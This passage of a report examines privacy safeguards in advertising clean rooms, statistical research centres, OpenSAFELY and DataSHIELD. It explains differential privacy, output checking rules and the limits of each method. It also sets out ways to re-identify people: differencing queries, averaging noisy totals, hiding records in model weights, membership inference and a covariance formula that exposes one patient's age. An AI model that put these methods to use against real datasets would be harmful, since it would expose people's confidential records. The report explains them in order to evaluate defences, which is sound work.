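Google's standard remedy is to compare each new result with the customer's earlier ones. *Difference checks* gives an example in which a campaign had 400 users in one result and 401 in the next, so the service drops the second figure. In another, two campaigns had 400 and 1,367 users, and later 402 and 1,367. The service drops the whole second result because the total has changed by only two people. The check compares the individual users behind the figures, so two groups of 400 with nobody in common would both pass.

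An honest analyst who repeats last week's query may lose part of the answer because a few late records have arrived, and each repetition gives the service more history to compare against. Google advises customers not to run several queries that end on the current day. The service can combine dropped lines into one, so that groups of 45 and 6 people appear as a single group of 51. This keeps the totals roughly right but loses the detail.

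A refusal can also leak information. If a service released a repeated result when nothing had changed but blocked it when one person had been added, the block would reveal that this person was in the data.

Another remedy is differential privacy, the added noise that BeeKeeperAI listed among its defences against untrusted developers. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person from all the results together. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's record, and for any set of results $S$,

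$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The newspaper would have been nearly as likely to see any given result if Jane Smith's record had been different. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. If the newspaper initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she bought the product, then with an epsilon of 1 the results can raise this to 73% at most.

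One person can change a count of buyers by no more than one, so a little noise is enough to hide any one person's purchase. In the simplest version, the typical error is $1/\varepsilon$, and the epsilons of successive queries add up. A total budget of 1 spread evenly over ten queries gives each an epsilon of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 buyers. The newspaper's two counts of 120 and 119 might come out as 127 and 131, and it would learn almost nothing about Jane Smith. An error of 10 is about 8% of 120 buyers but less than 0.1% of 12,000, so the noise barely affects a national campaign but can ruin a study of one small town. Spreading the same budget over 100 queries would raise the typical error to 100.

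AWS lets the data's owner choose the total privacy budget and the noise per query, and stops answering queries when the budget runs out. But the owner can choose weak protection, since AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* allows epsilon to be anything from 1 to 20. At 20, the guarantee allows a result to be 485 million times more likely with one version of Jane Smith's record than with another. Real queries may reveal far less than that, but the mathematical guarantee is almost worthless, and the companies can still truthfully say that they use differential privacy.

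An owner can also renew the budget every month, so a budget of 1 adds up to 12 over a year. AWS's *Differential privacy policy* warns that renewal lets unlimited information about the same rows leak over time, and recommends renewal only for companies that regularly bring in new data. The owner can raise the budget at any time but can't lower it after queries begin.

The method is also better suited to protecting one party's data than both parties' data. AWS does not let the company that receives the results apply it to its own table, and an analyst cannot combine tables from two providers if both tables use it.

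Google offers noise as an alternative to its difference checks. Google's *Noise injection* explains that the service caps how much each user can add to a total, because hiding one big spender would otherwise require a great deal of noise. If the cap is £200, a shopper who spent £5,000 counts as £200, and the total comes out too low. A higher cap reduces this error but requires more noise. Using noise lowers the minimum for most figures from 50 users to about 20. Google marks a figure as affected if the scale of the noise exceeds 5% of its value, and gives a result the worst rating if more than a quarter of its figures are affected.

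Customers can reduce the noise by computing the same total repeatedly and averaging the results. Ten repetitions cut the typical error to about a third, and Google starts to block customers who compute the same result more than about ten times.

A cap on the number of queries is easier to understand but gives less protection. In October 2025, AWS began to let data owners limit how many times anyone can analyse their data per day, week or month, or in total (AWS, 2025). A cap of 50 would stop the newspaper from working through all 1,000 subscribers but would not protect Jane Smith, because exposing her takes only two queries.

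### Running one company's model on another's customers

The AWS service can also run a proprietary model on a partner's data, as in the hospital tests. An advertiser might want to use data on a publisher's readers to test a model that predicts who will buy a product. The advertiser, as algorithm owner, packs the model into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The publisher, as data steward, allows the model to read its table, and a query selects the records. The model then trains on them or makes predictions, and the results go to a company the two chose when they set up the clean room. According to AWS, neither company has to show the other its data or model, so the data steward may be approving a program it has never read.

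Several settings restrict the output. They cap the size of exported files, remove personal details or numbers from error logs, and set the noise added to the model's performance figures to none, low, medium or high. The algorithm owner chooses these settings when it attaches the model, and the data steward decides whether to accept the package.

They would stop careless leaks better than deliberate ones. A size cap limits how much leaves but not what it contains, so a model's weights could still contain hidden records, as in the hospital case. Noise also protects scores less reliably than counts. One shopper can change a count of buyers by only one, but a model designed to leak data can make the whole score depend on one person's record, like the model that looked for the senator. Enough noise to hide that would make the score useless.

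AWS makes it hard to swap in a different model after approval. Nobody can edit a model once its owner has attached it, so every new version counts as a new model and needs new permission. However, AWS recommends that data stewards use a wildcard during the first few rounds of development, which permits any model a partner attaches. This saves work but removes code approval when the code is changing most. It would be safer to develop the model on invented data and approve one exact version for the real records. Google's *Ads Data Hub* supplies an artificial dataset, exempt from the privacy checks, on which analysts can practise their queries. Snowflake says its clean rooms similarly let a developer build and test a model outside, then bring in a fixed version to run from an approved template.

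### Where enclaves come in

None of these rules hides the data from the company that runs the service. AWS calls its clean rooms "secure logical boundaries" and builds them on its ordinary tools for managing access, encryption keys and logs. The service reads each company's data when a query runs and deletes its copy afterwards. Companies can keep some columns encrypted throughout, using a key they share with each other. For data they leave unencrypted, they trust AWS not to misuse it, as Ads Data Hub customers trust Google.

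Google does use an enclave for a narrower job called "confidential matching", which compares an advertiser's customer list with Google's users to build an audience. Google offers attestation as proof of how the enclave handles the data. Confidential matching is now the default way to build such audiences in one of Google's main tools, according to Google's *Confidential matching with encryption*. At launch, Google described clean rooms as "highly variable" and presented Ads Data Hub as the place for customised analysis, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Introduces Confidential Matching*.

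Matching is a good candidate for an enclave because the program hardly changes. An outsider can inspect it once and then check that its fingerprint stays the same. Customised analysis uses new code each time, so someone would have to inspect every program.

### The FTC's criticism and the industry's reply

In their November 2024 post, FTC staff argued that most clean-room services do not protect privacy by default. The services often start out open to both sides, so forgetting to add a restriction can expose data. The staff named no providers, and the criticism does not fit every service. On AWS, nobody can query a table until its owner writes a rule, and Google applies its minimum group sizes to everyone. But AWS also lets the owner set the minimum group size at 100 people or at 2, and approve either a single query or any query a partner writes. The fact that two companies used a clean room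 is therefore weak evidence of how well they protected people's privacy.

The staff also pointed out that clean rooms protect companies' interests, which may differ from those of the people in the records. A data seller can use one to let a buyer pick out exactly the records it lacks and pay only for those. Both companies would be satisfied, and the buyer would know more about the people in those records. Each additional service with access to the data also gives thieves another place to break in. The staff warned that disclosing data through a clean room is illegal whenever disclosing it another way would be, and noted that the agency had taken action against Zoom for allegedly overstating its encryption.

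The advertising industry has conceded much of this. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, its main trade body, examined clean rooms under US state privacy laws in a white paper. IAB (2025) had not seen a clean room for measuring or planning campaigns that handled only anonymous data and so fell outside those laws, but it argued that a clean room can take in personal data and produce anonymous results. It also warned that a company "sells" its customers' data to the clean room, in the legal sense, unless it has the right kind of contract with the operator. IAB Europe's *Clean Rooms, Myths and Realities* lists 16 questions to ask before choosing a provider, which suggests that providers don't all offer the same protection.

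IAB Tech Lab, which writes the industry's technical standards, has since made some of the protection more specific in draft guidelines, which it published in late July 2026 and opened for comment until 4 September. According to PPC Land, the draft forbids companies to upload sensitive identifiers without hashing, encrypting or otherwise protecting them. For clean rooms that use an enclave, it strongly recommends encryption, with the keys released only after attestation, so that the operator never sees the original values. Where data might pass through software without attestation, companies should also hash the values in case the encryption fails.

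That would be a real improvement on hashing alone, but enclaves remain optional. PPC Land reports that an earlier IAB Tech Lab standard for matching customer lists, PAIR 1.1, also treats an enclave as one of three possible set-ups. The new draft covers how data gets into a clean room but doesn't address which results may come out, so a newspaper and a grocer could follow all of it and still allow the two queries that expose Jane Smith.

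## Statistical research centres and the checking of outputs

National statistical offices hold business surveys, tax records and census forms that they have promised to keep confidential, but outside researchers could learn a great deal from them. Many offices therefore run a research centre, a closed computer system in which approved outsiders can work on the records but cannot remove anything without permission. Staff read the results before releasing them, whereas advertising clean rooms usually use software for this check.

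Suppose an economist wants to know whether a higher minimum wage made small firms hire fewer people. She logs in to the office's system and analyses the records there. If one firm's figures look odd, she can open them, find out why, change her method and try again. Neither the vendor in the hospital tests nor the newspaper in the clean room could look at individual records. No one has to approve each program she writes, although some offices instead run code researchers wrote without seeing the data. The office, as data steward, relies on having chosen her carefully and on checking what she takes out.

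### The Five Safes

These controls are usually described using the Five Safes, a framework from the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS). The ONS board received the framework in early 2003 with a proposal for a virtual research centre (Green and Ritchie, 2023, *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*). It initially split the problem of confidentiality into four parts. Its designers later added a fifth, the data themselves, so that the framework could also cover files open to the public. In *Five Safes*, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton attach a question to each part, and the ONS Secure Research Service has a control to match each one.

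| Element | Question | A control at ONS |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The UK Statistics Authority approves each project |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Researchers must train and gain accreditation |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | Researchers connect only from a secure room or an approved organisation |
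| Safe data | Could someone identify a person or firm in the data? | Researchers get records without names or other direct identifiers |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something confidential? | ONS staff check every result before release |

Where researchers work depends on the project. According to ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service*, some may work from home over their employer's secure network, while others must book a Safe Room or a SafePod, a small purpose-built booth.

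Desai and colleagues insist that "safe" is a matter of degree. An office can tighten or loosen each control, as long as the combination is good enough. If ONS put its business survey on the internet, it would have no control over who used it or where, so it would have to remove detail until nobody could recognise a firm. In the research centre the other four controls are strong, so the economist can have nearly all the detail. Removing detail is mostly a one-off expense, while a research centre has to pay staff to check results for as long as it stays open.

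The framework's designers worry more about careless or impatient users than about spies. According to Desai and colleagues, most breaches by academics are mistakes, and most of the rest happen because researchers ignore an inconvenient rule, not because they want to identify anyone. Strict rules can make this worse. Desai and colleagues knew of one case in which researchers had to destroy every copy of a file, including backups, at the end of their project, so they uploaded the file each morning and removed it each evening to avoid the nightly backup. Desai and colleagues prefer training that explains the reasons for the rules. They also doubt that senior academics are safer than junior ones, and report that data professionals tend to suspect the junior ones are safer.

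Project approval raises a different problem, because the results may embarrass whoever holds the data. Desai and colleagues ask what a statistical office should do about a project that might criticise it, but don't settle the question. A statistical office usually has little to lose from a study of the minimum wage, whereas a company that could veto tests of its own product would have much more to lose from them.

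### From request to release

When the economist has results, she asks the office to release them. The details differ between centres, but the process goes roughly like this.

1. She puts the results in a separate file and fills in a request form. An output can be a table, a passage of text or a whole paper, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. HBS (2026), Northern Ireland's research service for health records, also requires the counts behind every graph and a flat image with no data embedded in it. It tells researchers not to resubmit anything that it has already cleared.
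2. She explains what she did. Hundepool, a specialist in disclosure control, wants researchers to list the new variables they created and the subsets they selected, because a checker can't judge a number without knowing who is in it.
3. Two members of staff typically read the request, according to SACRO (2023), a statement of principles on automated checking. Hundepool would ideally pair someone from the research centre with an expert on the subject.
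4. The checkers give a verdict. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* describes three possibilities at that service, which gives researchers access to English GP records: approve, approve subject to changes, or reject.
5. If they refuse, she can change the result or argue. Desai and colleagues say that a checker should consider her case but need not accept it.

The party that holds the data therefore usually wins a dispute. For school records at ONS, the Department for Education's *DfE ONS statistical disclosure control policy* lets a researcher ask to release a count below the usual minimum if she can show that it is harmless. The count can be released only with the department's approval, and the department wants such requests only when the count is vital to the research.

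Checkers save time by sorting results by type before they look at the numbers. A regression coefficient, such as the average change in hiring for each extra pound on the minimum wage, summarises thousands of firms in one figure and is very hard to trace back to any of them. Hundepool classes coefficients as "safe", meaning that an office normally releases them unless it finds a reason not to, and tables as "unsafe", meaning that it holds them back until the researcher shows they are harmless.

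### What makes a table unsafe

The simplest test is a minimum count. Statistics Denmark's *SDC Output checking* sets it at 10 units (people or firms), and the Department for Education also uses 10. Statistics Denmark also refuses to release the maximum or minimum of a variable, because the highest salary in a town, for example, belongs to one person.

A table can reveal private information about individuals even when it describes a large group. If it shows that all 40 nurses at a clinic have had treatment for depression, it reveals that fact about each of them, although 40 is well above 10. Statistics Denmark calls this group disclosure and tells checkers to look for it.

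Another of its rules requires at least 10 degrees of freedom, meaning that a statistical model must have at least 10 more observations than quantities it estimates. A model with 12 coefficients fitted to 12 firms can match every firm's revenue exactly, so anyone who knew the firms' other characteristics could calculate their revenues from the coefficients.

Totals of money need further rules, because one firm can account for most of the sum. Suppose three firms in an industry have revenues of 80, 15 and 5, and the office wants to publish the total of 100. The second firm can subtract its own 15 and learn that the largest firm's revenue is at most 85, which is only about 6% above the true figure.

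The p% rule prevents this. If the total is $T$ and the two largest contributions are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the office withholds the total when

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1.$$

The left side, here 5, is the amount the smaller firms contribute to the total. It is also the second firm's error when it estimates the largest firm's revenue. With $p$ at 10, the right side is 8, so the office withholds the total. If $p$ were 5, the right side would be 4 and the office would publish the total. The rule is based on the second firm's estimate because that firm can subtract more from the total than any other competitor can. The third firm, for example, could only work out that the largest earns at most 95.

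A dominance rule is cruder. It withholds a total if the largest $n$ firms contribute more than $k$ per cent of it. With $n$ at 1 and $k$ at 75, it would withhold the total for the industry where one firm has 80. But it would allow publication for an industry with revenues of 50, 46 and 4, where the second firm can estimate the largest firm's revenue to within 8%. It would also withhold the total for an industry with one firm at 76 and 24 firms at 1 each, where no competitor can estimate the largest firm's revenue more closely than 99. The p% rule gets both cases right, though it assumes that firms don't share what they know. If the firms with 15 and 5 shared their figures, they could calculate the 80 exactly.

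*Producing Safe Tables* points out that neither rule helps with tables that count people, because each person adds one to the count and nobody can dominate it. Such tables usually rely on a minimum count, which is not always enough protection.

Withholding a figure is also useless if readers can work it out from the rest of the table. Suppose the office hides the 100 but publishes 180 and 120 for the region's other two industries and 400 for the region as a whole. Readers can then recover the 100 by subtraction. The office has to hide a second figure, perhaps the 120, so that readers learn only that the two hidden figures add up to 220. If the table also gives national totals for each industry, readers can recover the hidden figures by subtracting the other regions' figures from those totals, so the office has to hide figures in another region too. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure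 Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's statistics office, covers this practice, called secondary suppression, and checks on linked tables.

The economist could also allow differencing by accident, for example by publishing one table for all firms in an industry and another for those with fewer than 50 employees, when only one firm has 50 or more. A checker who sees only the second table will miss the problem.

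### Fixed rules or judgement

An office can apply these tests as fixed rules or as a starting point for discussion. Under fixed rules, a count of 9 fails and a count of 10 passes. *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, explains that official statistics offices mostly use fixed rules because they keep decisions consistent over time and between teams. The checker needs little statistical skill, and software can do much of the checking.

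In research, fixed rules block some safe results and allow some unsafe ones. They block a count of four left-handed people in a national survey, although nobody knows who took part, while a simple minimum count allows the table about the 40 nurses. Desai and colleagues recommend a principles-based approach, in which the minimum count of 10 is only a rule of thumb, so a checker can release a result that breaks it or refuse one that meets it. *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* describes this as an environment for negotiation between the researcher and the checker.

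The rules of thumb can be stricter than fixed rules would be, because the checker can always make an exception. Statistics Denmark first uses simple rules to pick out results that might be unsafe, and someone then looks at those more closely. Desai and colleagues cite a claim that the first centre to use the principles-based approach cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable European ones and answered researchers faster. They favour the approach and admit that costs are hard to compare between institutions.

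Negotiation works best when the researcher and the checker both want to release safe results and withhold unsafe ones. Parties who distrust each other may prefer fixed rules, because they can verify that a count was at least 10 but not that a checker used good judgement. Desai and colleagues mention a milder case at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where fixed rules make it easier to reconcile member states' different standards.

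### Delays and mistakes

Checking takes longer than researchers would like. OpenSAFELY aims to reply within 5 working days, and HBS allows up to 20 for final outputs. Before a planned move to a new system, ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days and said that recent requests had taken closer to 15 on average. At that rate, three rounds of checking would take nine weeks. According to ADR UK, ONS has since adopted a single level of clearance to speed up checking. Hundepool attributes the burden of checking to the centres' success, because a popular centre attracts more researchers, who produce more tables.

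Statistics Denmark notes that checkers can err by releasing something revealing or by withholding something harmless. ADRN, a British network for research on administrative data, wrote that many years of managing outputs had produced very few problems and that the remaining risk was negligible. Desai and colleagues likewise describe accidental breaches as almost non-existent. These accounts are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than a measured error rate. If a published table revealed a firm's revenue and a competitor quietly used it, the statistical office might never find out. Harmless results that checkers withheld are even less likely to appear in a record of breaches.

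The obvious way to measure mistakes would be to add deliberately unsafe tables to the queue and count how many the checkers catch. This would also show whether the second reader catches many that the first misses.

Software can do part of the checking. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes the tools of SACRO, a British project. The economist writes her analysis in her usual programming language, and a package called ACRO checks the results for disclosure risks. She can choose how to fix a problem, for example by merging two small groups, and a human checker approves the result. The paper contrasts this with older automatic systems, which it calls "strict and brittle" and which cannot deal with differencing.

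The main gain is that she learns of a count of 7 while she is still working on the table, not three weeks later. Routine tables should benefit most. A checker still has to handle unusual results and requests for exceptions, which take the most thought.

### Why a trained model is harder to clear

A checker can compare each count in a table of 40 with a minimum of 10. A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can say how many people's data shaped any one of them. The rule on degrees of freedom would block nearly all networks, including harmless ones, because a network often has more weights than there are people in its training data.

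Some models contain actual records. A nearest-neighbour model diagnoses a patient by finding the most similar earlier patients, so it has to contain those patients' data. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. If only one patient in the data is aged over 100 and lives in a certain town, the tree may have a branch for that patient alone, ending in their diagnosis. A checker can find such branches by counting the patients in each. A neural network may also have memorised that patient, but this is harder to detect.

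Anyone who takes a model away can also keep querying it. In a membership inference attack, someone uses the model's outputs to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If researchers trained a model only on patients from an HIV clinic, a correct guess that someone's record was included reveals that the person is infected.

*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that research centres' rules on outputs did not deal satisfactorily with trained models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) reported that researchers still could not take out the models they trained inside British centres, which prevented other scientists from reproducing their results. The paper cites a survey that found British centres short of the tools and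 knowledge to check models. The Industry Commons Foundation's *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI* lists the secure release of models among the weaknesses of existing centres in Europe.

GRAIMATTER, a British project, drew up recommendations for clearing trained models in 2022. Green and Ritchie cite its report, by Jefferson and colleagues, as concluding that the Five Safes can accommodate AI models. New ethical problems belong under projects, training for researchers and staff under people, and technical checks under outputs. A centre can use this to decide who should handle each problem, but its checkers still need a way to find out whether a given model leaks data.

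One attempt to check models before release is SACRO-ML, the software behind *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). It can assess risk before training, so that researchers don't spend weeks on a large model that the centre will probably refuse to release. After training, it runs simulated attacks on the model and measures how well they work.

A bad score is a good reason to refuse release, but a good score is less conclusive because it covers only the attacks that the software tried. Those attacks would probably miss records that a dishonest researcher had deliberately hidden in the weights, as in the hospital case. A centre that wrongly approves a model cannot recall it once copies exist.

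### The European rule for health data

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, makes output checking a legal duty. It sets up a system for reusing patient records in research and policymaking. Under Article 73, researchers with a permit may use the records only in a secure processing environment, which is much like a research centre. A national authority, the health data access body, must review each download request and make sure that only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics, leave the environment. The article also requires activity logs and regular audits, some by outsiders.

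Article 73 sets no minimum count and no p% rule. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to lay down technical requirements for the environments. The review is also difficult because whether data are anonymous depends on who sees them. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025), in *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment*, observe that the name Harry Smith may not identify anyone in a worldwide telephone directory but probably does in a classroom. So although the law forbids any release of personal data, the access body has to judge what counts as personal. Researchers may have to pay for the check.

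The most specific guidance so far on trained models is TEHDAS2's *Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026), a non-binding document from an EU-funded project. It covers federated learning, in which several environments train one model together and exchange weight updates instead of records. TEHDAS2 accepts that nobody can guarantee that these updates are anonymous, and would keep them within a network of trusted environments. The researcher could take out the finished model only after a privacy risk assessment and approval by the access body. A centre without good tests for models would still struggle to do this assessment.

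The regulation also has two provisions for cooperation between governments. If two or more countries ask, the Commission may run an environment that holds data from all of them. Applicants from outside the EU are eligible if their country either joins the system or gives EU researchers access on terms no stricter. The first provision relies on a neutral operator, and the second relies partly on reciprocity. However, the EU countries that would share an environment already have common laws and a common court.

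### A graphic equaliser or a house of cards

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue in *Not fit for Purpose* that the Five Safes framework lets organisations call their data safe without meeting any objective standard. They also argue that it does not favour strong technical protection, such as cryptography or differential privacy, over weak methods that attackers have already defeated, and that it encourages organisations to judge the risk only once, although the risk grows whenever somebody publishes another dataset that can be matched with the first.

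Culnane and colleagues' main objection is that the framework's other controls depend on the people being trustworthy. They compare the five elements to a house of cards, whereas supporters compare them to a graphic equaliser, on which turning up some controls can make up for others. A dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and then do something else. She can photograph her screen at home, and even in a locked room she can memorise a few figures. Intelligence agencies vet their staff far more thoroughly than universities do, and some staff still betray them. Culnane and colleagues regard physically secure rooms as a real improvement, but only with constant auditing and output checking, which they call costly and "inherently unscalable".

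Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues treat "safe" as an absolute standard, show that no such standard can exist, and then reject a framework that was never presented as meeting one. Green and Ritchie agree that organisations can use the Five Safes badly, and call one British public body's boast of being "Five Safes compliant" meaningless, but they blame the organisations rather than the framework. They also deny that numbers would make the framework more objective. Any estimate of the risk depends on guesses about an attacker's knowledge, motives and resources, so a probability with several decimal places may only look more reliable than a verbal judgement.

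The straw-man charge is only partly fair. Culnane and colleagues do complain about the word "safe", but they also say that safety is a position on a scale, and object that nobody has defined the scale or could apply it consistently. Green and Ritchie defend the lack of a scale as a strength, so this is a real disagreement rather than a misreading. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the elements depend on each other. Green and Ritchie write that the five elements are "very definitely not" independent, but Desai and colleagues, including Ritchie, had made independence their first precept, meaning that an office should consider each element separately before judging them together. A critic could easily have taken that as a claim about risk.

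Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom the controls are meant to stop. ONS deals mainly with researchers who want to publish papers and keep their access. Training, a monitored system and a second person checking each table seem to work well for them, but would not stop someone who took the job to copy the records. TEHDAS2 concedes that no technical measure can reliably make users behave, and warns that a cumbersome system tempts even honest users to copy figures from the screen. If the researcher might be an adversary, it is safer to prevent her from seeing the records at all.

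## OpenSAFELY and the approval of analysis code

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse GP records from across England without seeing the records themselves. Researchers write their programs using made-up data. A computer at the company that stores the real records then runs the programs, and the researchers see only the resulting tables and graphs. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford builds the software, and NHS England, which runs the health service, decides which projects may use it.

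Removing names from the records would not have been enough to protect patients' privacy. OpenSAFELY explains that a GP record contains so much detail that anyone free to search the database could use facts already in the press to find a celebrity's entire medical history. Researchers using OpenSAFELY cannot open a patient's record, unlike the economist at the statistical office, who could open a firm's record when its figures looked odd.

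### Writing a program without the data

A typical analysis goes through these steps.

1. The researcher describes the patients and variables she needs in ehrQL, a query language that the OpenSAFELY team wrote for health records. The software produces dummy data, a table with the same structure as the real one but filled with random values.
2. She writes her analysis in an ordinary programming language and tests it on the dummy data until it runs without errors. She keeps the code on GitHub, a website that records every change.
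3. She requests a run on the real records. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, the server creates an empty directory, copies in her files, runs them, keeps the outputs she specified and deletes the directory.
4. A public log shows who requested the run, for which project and when.
5. She looks at the results inside the secure environment and asks to take some of them out. Two trained checkers examine them first, much as at a statistical office.

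Dummy data also makes the code safe to publish, because the researcher has no patient details to copy into it. Someone who writes code while looking at real records may include a patient's details in a comment, so a research centre has to check that code before releasing it.

However, she can learn little about real patients from dummy data. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) explains that it doesn't reproduce the relationships between variables and can't show whether a study is feasible. A program may run perfectly on the dummy data even though the real records include only six patients with the disease in question. Synthetic data, which imitates the statistical patterns of real records, would be more informative, and *dsSynthetic* describes a tool that produces it for researchers who have trouble debugging code without seeing the data. But synthetic data usually derives from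 real records and may reveal something about them.

### A study of pharmacy consultations

Pharmacy First is an NHS service that began in January 2024. Pharmacists can supply medicines for seven common conditions, such as earache and sore throat, without a GP appointment. They must report each consultation to the patient's GP practice, and researchers wanted to know what these reports contained.

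At the time, OpenSAFELY accepted only work related to COVID-19, so the application presented the service as part of the pandemic recovery. NHS England checked that each project met this condition and had ethical approval or a suitable sponsor, according to OpenSAFELY's *Projects*. The study became project 173, and its public page, OpenSAFELY's *Analysis of the 'Pharmacy First' element in the plan to restore access*, names eight researchers and links to their code. The project had to leave out patients who had told their GP not to share their records for research. Projects 1 to 155 could include those patients under emergency pandemic powers.

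OpenSAFELY's *Pharmacy First data development* describes preparatory work on two fields that nobody had used on the platform before. One should show whether a prescription came from a pharmacy, and the other should link everything recorded during a single consultation. The researchers could not learn from dummy data how well practices filled in these fields, so they had to run code on the real records. The researchers also did not know which codes pharmacists' reports would use.

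OpenSAFELY's *Job request*, the log entry for one of the study's runs, shows that Milan Wiedemann requested the run and that it took 10 hours and 37 minutes. The program produced two tables of summary figures, labelled "moderately sensitive", which an approved researcher may view in the secure environment and ask to release. It also built a dataset of individual patients, labelled "highly sensitive", which researchers can analyse by running more code but cannot open. The entry includes a fingerprint, beginning 3012fb8, that identifies the exact version of the program.

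*Recording of Pharmacy First consultations in general practice records in England* (Kingsley, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reported 402,165 consultations by 340,710 patients in the first year, from a population of 26 million. People in deprived areas used the service more than others. Even by January 2025, only 36.3% of the recorded consultations included a condition, a medicine or both. OpenSAFELY leaves out free text, so these figures would exclude a diagnosis that a practice had recorded only in a typed note, and the researchers could not open any records to check for this.

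### What researchers may study

OpenSAFELY has grown well beyond its first pandemic studies. By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects and published more than 100 outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026).

However, the number of records available has recently fallen. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) gave a total of 58 million, held by the two main suppliers of GP record software, TPP and EMIS. By January 2026, researchers had temporarily lost access to the records of EMIS, now called Optum, while it and NHS England negotiated funding. TPP's records cover about 40% of England's population. Find Tender's *OpenSAFELY Re-development* (2025) lists a £2.27 million contract for Optum to build new access, with an estimated end date of 21 December 2026.

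The permitted purposes have become much broader. Under a 2025 order from the health secretary, researchers can study any healthcare topic in a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it. They can also audit clinical care, evaluate services and monitor the population's health, which they could already do for COVID-19. *OpenSAFELY data extraction* lists two new purposes, public health and health and social care planning. It also notes that NHS England must consult the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of GPs on every study.

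Applications for the pilot opened on 23 February 2026 and closed on 30 April. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), each project costs its team £25,000. OpenSAFELY (2026) told its oversight board in January that over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the wider service. NHS England's *PAG minutes 23rd June 2026* (2026) record that its advisers supported a study of whether eligibility for the shingles vaccine affects the risk of dementia.

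### Approving a purpose without approving the program

When NHS England approves a study of the shingles vaccine and dementia, it approves the study's purpose but not the exact analysis code, which the researchers may not have written yet.

Nobody else has to approve the program either. OpenSAFELY encourages researchers to have colleagues review their code, but Nab et al. say it doesn't enforce this. A researcher with an approved project can change her program and run it again the same day. On 12 June 2026, OpenSAFELY's log showed a failed run by a University of Manchester researcher and, less than three hours later, a successful run by the same researcher for the same project.

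OpenSAFELY relies on publication instead. Researchers must publish their code when they publish their results, or at most 12 months after it first runs on real records. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers from the platform had shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical papers in general. However, OpenSAFELY's claim that every line of code that runs is public is only true after this delay. Until then, outsiders may be able to see that a run took place but not what the program did.

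A dishonest researcher could exploit the delay, because the labels "highly sensitive" and "moderately sensitive" come from a file in her own project. She could write a program that finds a celebrity by age, town and a well-known operation, then puts the record in a small table labelled "moderately sensitive". OpenSAFELY automatically restricts very large files and certain file types, but this would do more to stop her from copying a million records than from viewing one. The output checkers should refuse to release the table, but she might already have read it on her screen.

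But the log would show her name, and OpenSAFELY's staff or an outside reader could eventually find the code. Under the user agreement, she could lose access and her employer could face unlimited liability. That should deter most academics, who have careers to lose.

Like EscrowAI's ledger, the log includes failed and repeated runs, so readers can see how many analyses a team tried before publishing one.

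### Approving the operations instead

An approver can also decide which operations any program may perform. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* allows most standard statistics but bars neural networks, random forests and large language models, even if the researcher doesn't plan to release the results. The reasons for the ban include privacy, the cost of computing and the difficulty of checking the outputs. Exceptions need written permission. Researchers also may not upload their own data, which makes it harder to do what the newspaper did when it exposed Jane Smith by editing its own list of subscribers.

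DataSHIELD, an open-source system that began in 2009, builds such limits into the software. It lets a researcher analyse records at several hospitals without moving them. She sends a command to each hospital's server, which returns a summary, and her computer combines the summaries. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) explain in *DataSHIELD* that for most analyses the result is mathematically identical to what she would get by pooling the records.

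She can call only functions on an approved list. Some create something on the server, such as a column of patients' ages in months, and return no data. The others return a summary if it passes certain checks. By default, the server blocks any table with a cell covering fewer than 3 people, and any model with more than about one unknown for every three patients. DataSHIELD has no equivalent of the ordinary "print" command, because that would display the records.

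Nobody has to read her program, and she gets her results immediately instead of waiting days for a checker. But a series of permitted commands can still expose a patient. Researchers at the University of Bonn found a way to do this using averages and covariances, which measure how two columns of numbers vary together. Suppose the analyst knows the position of one patient, $j$, in the data. She creates a column $v$ that contains 1 for that patient and 0 for everyone else. If $x$ is the column of ages and there are $n$ patients, then

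$$x_j=\bar{x}+(n-1)\,\mathrm{cov}(x,v).$$

With 101 patients, an average age of 40 and a covariance of 0.2, the patient must be 60 years old. Both figures the analyst requested summarise all 101 patients. A rule could forbid such an obvious column, but the analyst could use many columns that are less obvious and solve the resulting equations together. The Bonn researchers also found that adding random noise did not reliably stop their attack.

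DataSHIELD's *Vulnerability in federated analysis software* acknowledged the problem and said that exploiting it takes deliberate misuse by an authorised analyst. DataSHIELD's *Statement* added that exploiting the earlier weaknesses its developers knew of also required using several functions in sequence. So examining each function by itself isn't enough. The number of functions also keeps growing. Developers have contributed more than 20 packages of new ones, and *Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting* warns that these packages come without a warranty. A hospital that installs one has to decide whether to trust its author.

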